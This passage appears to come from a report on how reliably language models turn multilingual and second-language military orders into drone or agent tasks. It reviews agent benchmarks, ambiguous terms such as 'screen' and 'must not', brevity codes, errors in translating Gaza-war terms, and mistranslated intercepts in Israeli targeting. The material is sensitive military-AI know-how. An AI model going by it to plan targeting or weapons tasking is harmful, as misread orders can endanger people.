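| GPT-OSS-20B | Open | 64.2% | 53.8% | 30.9% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 52.9% | 40.7% | 34.2% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 40.9% | 29.3% | 6.4% | 84% |

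Nearly every model lost the most reliability in Amharic, an Ethiopian language with its own script. The closed models in the table are light versions, and every model ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so the table probably understates what a frontier model can do. A newer release didn't help much, since GPT-6 Luna lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu.

GPT-OSS-20B is the base of EdgeRunner 20B, the military model that runs on a laptop. If EdgeRunner has the same weakness, a unit that relies on it offline could have a system that is strong on American doctrine but fails half of the Amharic requests it would have handled in English. EdgeRunner's extra training may have reduced the weakness or made it worse.

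Monjur and colleagues illustrate a failure close to a tasking error. When a user asks in English for a product under a certain price, the agent searches, applies the price filter and picks a valid item. When the request is in Bengali, it finds the right kind of product but skips the filter and picks one over the limit. An agent that made this mistake with a drone order would send the right drone to the right place but omit the end time, such as "until 0530".

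### Does it matter which parts are in English?

A coalition system might receive an order in Estonian while everything else it holds is in English, or its plans, place names and reports might be in Estonian too. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference on customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms, translating one part of the system at a time into Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Filipino or Mandarin Chinese. A second model played the customer. The averages in this table, published in June, are on a scale from 0 to 1.

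| What was in the other language | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 |
| The conversation | 0.61 |
| The tool descriptions | 0.55 |
| The conversation, tool descriptions, policies and database | 0.51 |

The second row is the closest to an Estonian order sent to American software. It shows almost no loss on average, but some combinations did much worse. In telecoms, the open model Qwen3-235B fell from 0.36 in English to 0.16 in Filipino, and Kimi-K2.5 fell from nearly 1.00 to 0.85 in Thai.

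The bottom row resembles the situation of a national contingent that keeps its documents in its own language. Kimi-K2.5, the strongest agent in English, fell from 0.75 to 0.61. Across the three agents, scores were lowest in Thai (0.45) and highest in Chinese (0.58). Agents mostly failed by leaving out a required action, breaking one of the service's rules or misreading the request. Errors in tool inputs nearly tripled but were still much rarer than these failures.

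The third row probably overstates the loss from translating tool descriptions. It averages only two agents and apparently leaves out Kimi, which scored 0.78 with translated descriptions and 0.76 with English ones. The other two agents averaged about 0.58 in English, so their actual loss was nearer 0.03.

Nguyen and colleagues also mixed languages within one set of tools, as might happen if a coalition joined an American drone to a Korean sensor. They started with every tool description in English, then added Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese in turn, translating three descriptions into each. The average success of GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B fell from 0.68 to 0.55. Most of the drop came with the first added language, and the scores changed little after that.

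The estimated loss of 0.13, from 0.68 to 0.55, may also be too high. In the full results, the two agents average about 0.58 in English, while GPT-5-mini alone averages 0.69. If the 0.68 is for GPT-5-mini alone and the 0.55 is for both agents, most of the drop comes from comparing different sets of agents. The safest reading is that mixing languages in tool descriptions lowers the score by between almost nothing and 0.13.

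### Reading well and following instructions

Developers often advertise the languages a model handles by citing its scores on reading tests, in which it answers multiple-choice questions about a passage. Ojewale and colleagues compared such tests with a test of how well models follow instructions. They translated 371 prompts containing rules that software can check, such as "do not use commas" or "write at least 300 words", and had native speakers correct the translations. This table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop.

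| Test | English | Spanish | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 89.6% | 69.1% | 29.7% |
| Prompts with every instruction followed | 87.6% | 56.6% | 49.9% | 17.8% |

The model scored 3 points lower on reading and 31 points lower on following instructions in Spanish than in English. Aya Expanse 32B, which its maker markets as multilingual, lost about 4 points on reading and 26 on following instructions across English, French and Spanish. A tasking model has to follow limits such as "until 0530", which are more like the instruction "at least 300 words" than a reading question. A supplier's claim of 90% on a Ukrainian reading test is therefore weak evidence that a model will obey a Ukrainian order.

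The contrast between following instructions and reading is strongest among languages with plenty of text. With Yoruba included, five of the six models lost more on reading than on instructions, because reading scores had fallen close to chance. The contrast also depends on which test is compared with instruction-following. Across English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, Mixtral 8x7B lost about 31 points both on following instructions and on a general-knowledge test. All six models were open, had 7 to about 47 billion parameters and are old by 2026 standards, so stronger models may show a smaller gap.

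### Which coalition languages have agent results?

These tests mostly cover languages that have many speakers or that the researchers could check, but armies choose partners for other reasons. The table lists six languages from real or likely coalitions alongside the four agent tests above.

| Language | In the four agent tests? | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | Yes, in the test by Kuang and colleagues | One of eight medium-resource languages, in which agents solved 42% to 48% of tasks |
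| Tagalog | Yes, as Filipino, in the test by Nguyen and colleagues | 0.51 with everything translated, against 0.62 in English |
| Ukrainian | No | Russian and Belarusian, which are related |
| Estonian | No | No close relative |
| Pashto | No | Urdu, which has a similar script |
| Dari | No | Urdu, for its script; Dari is a form of Persian, which none of the four covers |

A model's score in one language is a risky guide to its reliability in a related one. There is far more text in Russian than in Ukrainian, so a Russian score probably overstates reliability in Ukrainian, and a model may confuse the two languages' similar words and place names. Belarusian has less text than Ukrainian, so a Belarusian score may understate reliability in Ukrainian. Urdu and Pashto share most of their letters, but a model that reads one does not necessarily understand the other.

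Other tests may cover some of these languages. An army that plans to use a model in Estonian would still need its own test, with orders written by Estonian soldiers, because tasks translated from English don't reflect what Estonians naturally abbreviate or leave unsaid.

### How far shopping resembles tasking

A shopping agent fills in a product, an address, a delivery date and a price limit, much as a tasking agent fills in an object, a place, a time and limits on the task. Both have to pick the right command, look up names and stop when the request is complete. A tasking agent could therefore also skip a limit, repeat a failed search or make the wrong number of changes, as shopping agents tend to do.

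The size of the loss on web tasks may not carry over to military orders, because web tasks take many steps and each step is a chance to fail. If a task needs n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, it succeeds with probability pⁿ. Suppose the website tasks took ten equally hard steps. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores would then mean 98.4% reliability per step in English and 96.3% in Amharic. An order that needed only three steps would succeed 95% of the time in English and 89% in Amharic, a loss of 6 points instead of 17. This probably understates the loss for a tasking system, because a model that misunderstands the order at the start gets every later step wrong too.

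None of the four tests includes orders that mix languages, such as an Estonian order that keeps BINGO and TF in English. Keeping the code words in English might help, since the model has seen them more often in that form, or the surrounding Estonian might remove the clues that mark "bingo" as a fuel report. Translating the military terms themselves is a separate problem.

The shopping scores count a wrong item and an unfinished purchase equally as failures. A wrong item can usually be returned, but a drone that flies to the wrong place is usually more dangerous than one that does nothing. Two agents with the same score in Ukrainian could therefore pose very different risks if they controlled drones.

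### Commanding robots in many languages

Robot experiments are closer to tasking because the commands concern movement and places. *ReLI* (2025) covers 140 languages, including some with few speakers and little text. Its tasks fall into five groups: going to a place or in a direction, controlling small movements, answering questions, going to a named object and reasoning from a description. Some commands contain numbers the robot must follow exactly or conditions it must check with its sensors. The Pentagon's sample order, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", similarly includes a direction and an exact distance.

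In one demonstration, a robot follows a series of commands in low-resource languages and reports back in a chat window. This shows that commands in those languages can be turned into movement, which is useful because much of the other evidence comes from tests on a computer, but it doesn't show how often the process fails. The commands also describe the task in ordinary words, whereas an officer might write "screen" and expect the crew to know what that involves.

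In *CommandSwarm* (2026), operators command groups of robots by speaking or typing in several languages. A model turns each command into a behaviour tree, a structured plan of actions and the conditions for starting them. The paper evaluates translation as part of the whole system, which is the right approach for tasking because a translation can read well and still produce the wrong action.

The system filters out unsafe commands and rejects any plan that is malformed or uses an action outside an approved list. The list stops a model from inventing a manoeuvre the robots can't perform, but like other checks on a plan's form, it wouldn't catch an approved action aimed at the wrong sector.

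## What happens when coalition partners give orders in second-language English?

When coalition officers write orders in second-language English, strong models seem to handle clumsy wording fairly well if the meaning is still clear. A false friend or a wrong modal verb is more dangerous, because it can change what the order means while leaving the English correct. The published tests include almost no errors of this kind.

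### How coalitions choose and grade a working language

NATO's official languages are English and French, but partner nations deal with each other almost exclusively in English, according to Angry Staff Officer's first-hand account, *NATO Operations and the Unifying Power of a Common Language* (2022). A coalition formed for one operation has no treaty that specifies a working language and tends to use the language of the country that supplies the headquarters. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) accepts that English is the military's shared language but argues that English-speaking armies still need linguists.

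NATO members grade their people's language skills on a common scale set by the STANAG 6001 agreement. NATO's *Language Proficiency Levels* (2016) defines the scale from 0 (no proficiency) to 5 (highly articulate native). Each person gets four digits, for listening, speaking, reading and writing in that order. An officer graded 3321 listens and speaks at level 3, reads at level 2 and writes at level 1. Countries use these profiles to state how much English a post requires. The writing grade, which is this officer's lowest, matters most for software that takes typed orders.

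| Writing level | What the person can write | What errors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, survival | Notes and short, simple sentences | Errors are frequent, but readers used to learners can follow |
| 2, functional | Routine memos, brief reports, instructions | Errors may sometimes distort meaning |
| 3, professional | Documents on professional subjects | Errors are occasional and don't hinder understanding |
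| 4, expert | Precise text for any professional purpose | The scale mentions none |

The scale first lists giving instructions at Level 2. An officer can therefore have the right language level for a post that involves writing orders and still occasionally write one that means something other than what they intended.

The grade also doesn't measure military vocabulary, since NATO defines proficiency as general, unrehearsed ability. In a sample level 2 task from the Royal Danish Defence College's *Sprogtest iht ATrainP-5*, candidates write a short report to the commanding officer about money missing from a barracks office. They could do this well without knowing brevity codes such as BINGO.

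### Who misunderstands whom?

Nobody seems to have published a count of misunderstandings inside a multinational headquarters. The nearest thing is a questionnaire described in *Capacity Language Building in NATO*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-linked air power institute. It asks deployed personnel about 32 tasks, including how often they did them and how hard they expected them to be. The questionnaire follows a 2006 Romanian report that compared the English NATO required of soldiers with the English they had needed on missions.

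Native speakers appear to cause some of the trouble. A level 3 listener on NATO's grading scale has professional English but may not understand native speakers who talk very fast or use slang, regional expressions or dialect. A Dane and an Estonian who both learned textbook English may understand each other better than either understands a Scot.

Native speakers from different countries also misunderstand each other. *Unfamiliar allies*, Gehrmann's study of Australian troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, reports significant communication problems with Western allies as well as with Afghans and Iraqis. To table a proposal means to put it forward for discussion in British English but to set it aside in American English, so "Table the northern route" could mean to start planning the route or to stop.

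### "A bit sticky" at the Imjin River

The best-known case of this kind comes from the Korean War, when the British 29th Brigade fought a Chinese offensive at the Imjin River from 22 to 25 April 1951 (National Army Museum, *Battle of the Imjin River*). One of its battalions, the Glosters, was cut off. In the version told by War History Online's *The Miscommunication That Doomed the 'Glorious Glosters'*, Brigadier Thomas Brodie told his American superior, Major General Robert Soule, "Things are a bit sticky, sir." He meant that the position was desperate, but Soule took him to mean that the Glosters were holding and sent no extra support.

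The remark itself is probably genuine. *More on That Sticky Situation at the Imjin River* (2016), a personal blog post that traces the story, concludes that it isn't a legend. But the post's sources seem to be British, among them the battalion's adjutant, Anthony Farrar-Hockley, so its account of what Soule thought comes from them rather than from Soule.

The claim that Soule sent no help is doubtful. A US Army history reproduced by Korean War Online records that early on 24 April Soule told Brodie to move a reserve battalion into the gap beside the Glosters and to send tanks and infantry up the road to reinforce them. Soule evidently knew by then that they were in trouble. Brodie's understatement may have delayed or reduced the help, but it didn't stop Soule from ordering it.

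A model that summarises British reports for an American commander has to interpret the same kind of understatement. It might do better than Soule, because it has trained on a great deal of British English and quite possibly on this anecdote. But it could also turn "a bit sticky" into "minor difficulties", a faithful paraphrase of the words that would badly understate the danger.

### The Bambini-Code

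During the Second World War, the Swiss Air Force developed a brevity code of about 500 words for use over poor radio links. Many of the words sound Italian because words with many vowels are easier to tell apart through noise. *Bambini*, Italian for "children", meant "all our aircraft".

In the 1990s, when Swiss pilots trained in the United States to fly the F/A-18 Hornet, nobody there understood their air force's code. The Swiss air force replaced it with the NATO standard code in 1998. It also switched from metric units to feet and miles per hour, but kept litres for fuel. A fuel figure of 1,000 without a unit can therefore still mislead someone who assumes pounds, because 1,000 litres of jet fuel weigh about 1,760 pounds.

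The problem was that the pilots, like the soldiers who named the Bakery, had a private vocabulary, and perfect grammar wouldn't have helped. Some of their words also looked familiar. *Angeli* meant friendly aircraft, while ANGELS on the American list gives a friendly aircraft's height in thousands of feet. *Atlanta* meant west. A model could read "two Angeli, Atlanta", a report of two friendly aircraft to the west, as an aircraft at 2,000 feet over a city in Georgia.

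### Terms and abbreviations that allies use differently

American and NATO brevity lists still differ in places, and so do abbreviations. On NATO's language scale, a profile is an SLP in English and a PLS in French, and the code for listening is L in English and CP in French. To an American soldier, CP means a command post, which is abbreviated in French as PC, for *poste de commandement*. If a French officer types "Send the drone video to the PC", a model is likely to interpret "PC" as a computer, and nothing in the sentence contradicts that.

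A coalition partner may also use the doctrinal term "control" with another army's meaning, as the Estonian officer did with "screen". In US Army doctrine, controlling an area means keeping enough of a hold on it to stop the enemy using it, while the Danish verb *kontrollere* and the Estonian *kontrollima* commonly mean "to check".

### Small errors that change a task

These orders are invented. Each allows at least two readings.

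| Feature | Order | What the writer meant | What a model could understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| False friend (Danish) | Control the bridge at 0500 | Check the bridge | Take hold of the bridge |
| Missing article | Follow truck on north road | The truck reported earlier | Any truck that appears |
| Missing preposition | Reduce height 50 metres | Come down to 50 metres | Come down by 50 metres |
| Weak modal verb | Kestrel 2 should leave the ridge by 0530 | It must leave | Leaving is advisable |
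| Modal verb with "not" (German) | Kestrel 2 must not wait for the relief | It needn't wait | It is forbidden to wait |
| Tense | Kestrel 2 screens the north flank until 0530 | An order | A report of what it is doing |
| Literal rendering (French) | Illuminate the north road | Scout the road | Light it up with flares |
| Switch of language (Estonian) | Hold at the ridge kuni 0530 | Hold until 05:30 | Start holding at 05:30 |

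The German *muss nicht* means "doesn't have to", so a German speaker can write "must not" when they mean "need not". French soldiers use *éclairer*, literally "to light up", for scouting ahead. The Estonian *kuni* means "until", and a model that missed it could read an end time as a start time.

A grammar checker would find no errors in several of these orders, including "must not wait". Missing articles would be a poor warning sign, because native speakers also drop them in clipped military writing.

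Times are usually clear because armies write them as four digits, but informal messages may not follow this format. Danes and Estonians call 5:30 "half six" (*halv seks*, *pool kuus*), which means 6:30 in British English. If the Danish staff officer typed "screen until half six", the drone could stay out an hour longer than he wanted, perhaps past the limit of its battery.

### What happens when models read learner English

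Researchers mostly test how models handle second-language English by rewriting standard questions as a learner might put them. In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built software that replaces difficult words with simpler ones, then has a model add typical learner errors one at a time. For example, "twice as many cars" becomes "twice many car". They rewrote six sets of test questions into 18 regional dialects and 20 kinds of second-language English, then tested seven models on them. The largest fall in accuracy was 46.3% for second-language English and 12.5% for a dialect. Models that specialise in reasoning lost less accuracy.

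In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to newer models. They imitated the English of beginners from eight first-language backgrounds, including Arabic, German and Russian, and separately added typing errors at three rates. On a general-knowledge test, ChatGPT-5.2's score fell from 85.7% to between 68.8% (Arabic speakers) and 73.7% (French speakers).

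A second test, of how well models follow explicit instructions, is closer to tasking. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Standard English | Beginner's English | Standard English with the most typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0.784 | 0.643 | 0.529 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.747 | 0.741 | 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.567 | 0.502 | 0.434 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.560 | 0.502 | 0.377 |

Typos did more harm than beginner's English in every model tested. This matters for orders because native speakers also make typos when typing on a tablet in the cold.

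Liu and colleagues also measured how the two problems combine:

interaction = loss from learner English + loss from typos − loss from both together

A positive value means that the losses overlap. On the knowledge test, Llama 3 8B lost 20.6 points to learner English and 19.1 to the heaviest typos, but with both it lost 26.9, less than their sum of 39.7. On instruction following, DeepSeek's losses compounded instead. Learner English alone hardly affected it, but with typos added it lost on average 0.063 more than the two separate losses would predict. A supplier who tested it only on learner English without typos would miss this.

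These tests probably exaggerate the problem for coalition officers, because the rewrites imitate basic English, nearer to NATO's writing level 1 than to level 3. Replacing difficult words with easy ones may also remove the technical term that a knowledge question depends on.

### Grammar, word choice or a guess about the writer?

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tried to separate the causes. They took real requests that Chinese speakers had made to chatbots and had a model translate each into English at several levels of skill, separately varying content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). They then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models, and another model graded the replies out of 5.

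Replies scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each step up a four-step scale on any of the prompt qualities kept in the analysis. A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. Content and mechanics had larger effects than vocabulary and grammar. In a second comparison, of prompts with closely matched meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse replies.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities, although their own result for mechanics fits this poorly. The conclusion does hold for the style of the replies, since models rarely copied a user's spelling errors but did mirror weak organisation. The tasks were all writing jobs such as editing and fiction, and the grading model's scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with people's scores.

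Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, also found that spelling errors did the most damage. They added seven patterns of error to the translation instructions given to six models, but left the text to be translated unchanged. Beginner phrasing, such as "Make this text in" followed by the language, did little harm. Where errors did hurt, the models mostly still translated well but followed instructions less closely, for example by adding unwanted text or using the wrong language. In tasking, the risk is again that a model will skip a limit stated in the order.

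A model might also treat a writer differently because it takes the writer for a foreigner. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, collected 12,519 prompts from 124 people and told the models, truthfully or not, whether the writer was a native speaker. Claude 3 Sonnet had these accuracies on questions with an objective answer:

| Who wrote the prompt | Told "native speaker" | Told "non-native speaker" |
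|---|---|---|
| A native speaker | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| A non-native speaker | 0.87 | 0.63 |

Labeling the writer a non-native speaker caused the drop in scores, and the writer's actual English caused almost none of it. Sonnet answered some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian because it had been told to respond as if to a non-native speaker. GPT-4o's scores didn't change. Both models are old, so newer ones may behave better, but a control system that puts the operator's nationality or language grade into the model's context should be tested with and without that information.

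Of the three causes, the model's guess about the writer has the weakest support in current models. Grammar mistakes do little damage by themselves. Word choice matters more when a vague term replaces a precise one. Spelling mistakes, a separate problem, seem to do more harm than any of the three when a model has to follow instructions.

### Switching languages in mid-sentence

Officers who share a first language often mix it with English. *Lost in the Mix* (2025) tested models on mixed-language text and found that inserting Arabic, Chinese, French or German words into English lowered their comprehension, while inserting English words into another language often improved it. So a model may understand an Estonian order that keeps BINGO and TF in English better than an English order containing the Estonian word *kuni*, although the study didn't test Estonian or military codes.

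Some models, most clearly the Qwen family, did better when warned that mixed text was coming. Llama 8B didn't benefit from the warning but partly recovered after further training on mixed text.

### Do models cope better than hurried people?

A model may well handle learner English better than a tired watch officer, who can lose patience with strange word order. It has trained on a great deal of text by second-language writers. Reusens and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given no label, scored 0.94 on prompts by native speakers and 0.93 on prompts by others. Most of their non-native writers were advanced speakers, as officers in international posts often are. DeepSeek's score dropped even less, by 0.006, on beginner's English.

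None of these studies gave the same prompts to people working under time pressure, so the comparison with human readers is a plausible guess. The tests also try to keep the meaning of each prompt constant. Lee and colleagues' software, for instance, discards any rewrite that a checking model judges to have changed the meaning. This is sensible for measuring how models handle clumsy English, but it removes the kind of error that makes "must not wait" dangerous.

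A human reader may have the advantage with those errors. An American who has shared an office with a Dane for a month knows what he means by "control". A German officer would probably catch "must not wait" at once, having made the same mistake at school. A model has learned German too, but nothing in the order indicates that German is relevant.

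## What goes wrong when military terms are machine-translated?

A translation system can get a military term wrong in two ways. It may translate the word in its everyday sense. Or it may recognise the military sense but pick the wrong term from the other army's vocabulary, which may not contain an exact match. In a 2025 study of war vocabulary, Google Translate turned "mortar", the weapon, into cement mortar. Press reports from Israel describe similar mistakes in intelligence work, though in intercepted messages, not orders.

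### Two steps for every term

To translate "screen" in the Kestrel order, a system has to identify the Army's sense of the word and then find an Estonian term for a force that watches but isn't expected to do much fighting. If the nearest Estonian term includes fighting, the crew gets an order to do more of it than the Danish officer intended. Translating back into English can also change the order if the system replaces "screen" with "cover". In US doctrine, "cover" is a separate task in which a force fights on its own, away from the main body, though the two words may look like synonyms.

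The two steps multiply:

chance of a right translation = chance of recognising the sense × chance of then finding the right counterpart

If each of the two steps in translating a term worked 90% of the time, an invented figure, 81% of terms would come out right. About 66% would survive translation from English into Estonian and back, assuming no error cancelled another. Some designers prefer systems that translate every order into English first, which adds these two steps for each term.

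Translation also makes misreadings harder to notice. If a model misreads "mortar" in an English order, a soldier can still see the word and may notice the problem. But if the model translates it into Arabic as "cement mortar", someone who reads only the Arabic can't tell that the English word had two meanings.

### Gaza war terms in Copilot and Google Translate

In *AI Translation of the Gaza-Israel War Terminology*, Al-Jarf (2025) used Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot to translate 250 terms from news coverage of the war. About two-thirds were translated from English into Arabic, and the rest from Arabic into English. Most had no surrounding sentence. The list mixes weapons, units and operations with politicians, hospitals and refugee camps, so only part of it is military vocabulary.

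These are some of the mistakes:

| Term | System | What the translation means |
|---|---|---|
| mortar | Google Translate | Cement mortar |
| chief of staff | Google Translate | Head of the workers |
| accurate mortar shells | Copilot | Accurate artillery shells |
| brigades of the Israeli Defense Forces | Copilot | Battalions of the Israeli Defense Forces |
| Breaking Dawn (an Israeli operation) | Copilot | Dawn today |
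| Sofa bush (a place) | Google Translate | A couch shrub |
| Decoy and attack drones (from Arabic) | Google Translate | "Occupational marches" |

The last mistake comes from Arabic spelling, which usually leaves out the marks that distinguish the word for drones from the word for marches.

Google Translate did better with two of these terms when they appeared in longer phrases. It translated "accurate mortar shells" correctly, and both systems got "Chief of Staff of the Israeli Defense Forces, Herzi Halevy" right. Two examples aren't much evidence, but they fit what Wu and Xiao's study suggests about terms without context. A typed report that reads "Mortar, north ridge" gives a system little more context than the word "mortar" alone.

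Copilot translated "brigade" as "battalion" in every English item that contained the word, even in longer phrases. An Arabic *liwa*, or brigade, usually consists of two to five battalions, so a commander who read the translation would expect a much smaller force. News coverage may be part of the reason. The Arabic name of Hamas's armed wing uses the word for battalions, and the name of Islamic Jihad's uses the word for companies, but English-language media call both "Brigades". Copilot's training data probably contains many examples of "brigades" paired with the names of smaller units.

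Some terms have no exact counterpart. The Arabic *sarukh* can mean a rocket or a missile, whereas military English usually reserves "missile" for guided weapons. Copilot translated it as "missile" throughout, and Google Translate used "rocket". Al-Jarf accepts both, which is reasonable for a newspaper, but an air-defence crew would want to know whether the incoming weapon was guided.

Machine translation can narrow the meaning of "casualties", which in military English covers the dead, the wounded and the missing. Copilot translated it into Arabic as "victims" and Google Translate as "injuries". A medical team that read Google's version of "six casualties" would expect six wounded people, when some of them might be dead.

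The systems got names wrong because they translated the names' meanings. "Breaking Dawn" became a time, which a tasking system could enter in its field for times. In "Baha timing", which refers to the dead Palestinian commander Bahaa Abul-Ata, Google Translate took "Baha" for a city in Saudi Arabia. A system that translated the place name "the Bakery" in this way would write the Estonian for a bread shop, which wouldn't match the name in the battalion's list of places.

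Some translations left out names. Copilot dropped "Kornet" from "Russian-made Kornet anti-tank missiles", and Google Translate dropped "Rajum", the name of a rocket system. Both translations read smoothly, so a reader without the original wouldn't notice the omission.

### How much weight the study can bear

Al-Jarf's figures are only a rough guide to how often the systems failed. Google Translate and Copilot gave the same correct translation for 38% of the English terms and different correct translations for another 18%. Google Translate alone seems to have been right on another 22%, and Copilot alone on 20%, which would mean each got about three-quarters of the English terms right. Both were right on 84% of the Arabic terms, so they did better translating into English than out of it.

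The paper's totals are inconsistent, however. It gives the share of correct translations in different words as 15% for the whole sample, which is impossible if the share was 18% for the English terms and 26% for the Arabic ones. Some of the marking also looks wrong. The list of correct translations includes "Golani Brigade" with the Arabic for "battalion", although the paper criticises Copilot elsewhere for the same mistake. "Occupational marches" appears among pairs of acceptable alternatives.

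The paper also confuses Microsoft Copilot with GitHub Copilot, a separate assistant for programmers. A careful reviewer should have caught these problems, so publication in the *International Journal of Linguistics, Literature and Translation* is little assurance of the paper's quality. Its examples are still useful because any Arabic speaker can check them, but its percentages deserve little trust.

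The journal accepted the paper in January 2025, so the tests were run in 2024 or the first weeks of 2025. Both companies have probably changed the models behind these products since then, and a current system might well translate "mortar" correctly on its own.

### Does it help to name the field?

One obvious remedy is to tell the system what field a text belongs to. Man, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DMDTEval*, tested this on English words that need different Chinese translations in different fields. "Power", for example, should become the Chinese for "energy" in a science text and the Chinese for "authority" in a news report about a politician. The researchers found such words by comparing existing translations from education, law, news, science and everyday speech. People then marked the words in the test sentences. The score is

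accuracy = m / n

where n is the number of ambiguous words and m is the number translated in the right sense for the field.

The table shows the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B, the best of five small open models in an earlier comparison.

| How the model worked | Field not named | Field named |
|---|---|---|
| Translated directly | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| Read the sentence first, then translated | 45.6% | 46.5% |
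| Saw five sample translations | 42.1% | 38.5% |
| Reviewed its own first attempt | 43.4% | 44.2% |

Naming the field helped a little in three cases but hurt when the model also had sample translations. Labelling every word with its field, instead of the whole sentence, lowered the direct score to 39.1%. The score was lowest, at 36.7%, when the model had to identify the field itself before translating. On science texts, this step lowered the score by 15 points compared with just reading and translating.

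The designers of a coalition's tasking software know that its text is military, so the software shouldn't have to infer the domain, but "military" may be too broad a label. BLACKOUT means one thing in messages to aircraft and another in messages between ships, so the software would also need to specify the kind of operation, and it could specify the wrong one.

General measures of translation quality barely reflected these differences. Man and colleagues report scores from COMET, a program that rates translations, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 85.6 when the model read the sentence and translated it. When the model had to guess the field first, the average rose to 85.8, but accuracy on the ambiguous words fell by nearly nine points. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a good COMET score for a system that gets most ambiguous terms wrong.

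Accuracy below 50% may look worse than it is. If the scoring required the same Chinese word as the reference translation, it would have counted acceptable synonyms as errors. The words were also chosen because they were ambiguous, and many words in a military order aren't.

None of the texts was military, and the models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra would perform. Astra follows a stated definition almost perfectly in English, which suggests that it would gain more from a label or a glossary than these models did. Software that must run offline might still depend on a model about this size.

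### Mistranslated intercepts in Israel

The clearest public accounts of mistranslation in military use come from the Israeli armed forces. They concern intercepted Arabic messages, not orders, and rest largely on unnamed sources. They can show how such a mistake happens, but they give no error rate.

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. Staff can then check the results against the military's own targeting systems. One intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. He didn't say how many or whether any led to a strike.

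An officer described a case in which a machine mistranslated an Arabic word that means both "payment" and the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The person checking the translation didn't notice at first. The error could have put people talking about payments on target lists, but the officer happened to be there and caught it.

The software gave a military meaning to a word the speakers used in its ordinary sense, which is the reverse of misreading BINGO. A tasking system set up to treat every message as military could likewise mistake "Bingo at 1900", an invitation to a games night, for a fuel report. Naming the field, which helped slightly in the Chinese test, could make this error more likely.

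The payment case has changed in retelling. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, the shorter article by Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), includes the officer's general claim but not the case itself. In August 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, retold the case in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. In her version, the software mistook "payment" for "payload" and added people to a target list before somebody caught the error.

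Khlaaf cites the Associated Press (AP) investigation, but the longer AP text refers to a grip, not a payload, and says only that the error could have added people to lists. The AP version is also more plausible, since "payment" and "payload" look alike in English but this translation was from Arabic into Hebrew. Khlaaf blames a large language model, but the officer's account doesn't identify the software.

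The Israeli military told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated phone conversation used to identify a target, and that its AI tools make intelligence work more accurate. The payment case shows that a reviewer can miss a word with two plausible meanings even while checking for errors, though it doesn't show that reviewers usually fail. According to the AP report, hearing the original audio or seeing the translated transcript takes an extra step, and the officer worried that young colleagues under pressure to find targets would jump to conclusions.

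### Slang and watermelons

A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes AI systems having trouble with Arabic inside Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Two former senior military leaders said an internal audit found that some systems failed to interpret key slang words and phrases. Two people also said an audit, possibly the same one, found one language system less accurate than a human officer. The article gives no scores for either finding and doesn't name the systems.

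One source recalled that Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, "watermelon", as code for a bomb. The software couldn't distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. "Do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" the source asked. The NZ Herald dates the problem to before the unit's reorganisation under Yossi Sariel, who took command in February 2021, so the software probably predates today's language models.

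Even a perfect translator would have written "watermelon", because that is what *batikh* means. Only the people who had agreed on the second meaning knew it, just as only one battalion knows which building "last red barn" refers to. Hamas was hiding its meaning from listeners, but the battalion wants its drone to identify the building, so it can define the phrase in a list.

People who know the language are the main protection against misread slang and ordinary mistranslations, and the Israeli military points to them in its reply. But three people cited by the NZ Herald said Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists as it shifted towards engineering. One of them said that by October 2023, 60% of its employees worked in engineering and technical roles, twice as many as a decade earlier. A coalition checking Pashto or Estonian translations would probably have far fewer speakers to draw on than Israel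 has for Arabic.

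## How does a misread word become a wrong task?

A misread word becomes a wrong task when it changes what the model writes in a tool call, the software accepts the call, and nobody stops the resulting action in time. Many misreadings do no damage because they fail one of these conditions. No public study seems to trace a misread military term through to a drone's action, so the evidence comes from simulated robots, software agents and hospitals.

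Suppose Kestrel 2 carries a small weapon and the commander adds a firing rule to the earlier order:

> Kestrel 2, from the Bakery, screen the TF's north flank until 0530. Weapons tight. Report BINGO.

The order contains six special terms: Kestrel 2, the Bakery, screen, TF, weapons tight and BINGO. A misreading can have six kinds of outcome.

| Outcome | How it could happen with this order |
|---|---|
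| No effect | The model expands TF as "tank force", but the map shows only one friendly force, so it picks the right one |
| Stalled task | A map search for the Bakery finds nothing and the drone stays on the ground |
| Question to the sender | The model asks which building is the Bakery |
| Wrong object | The model takes TF for a neighbouring task force and watches that one's flank |
| Wrong action | The model reads "screen" as an order to lay a smoke screen |
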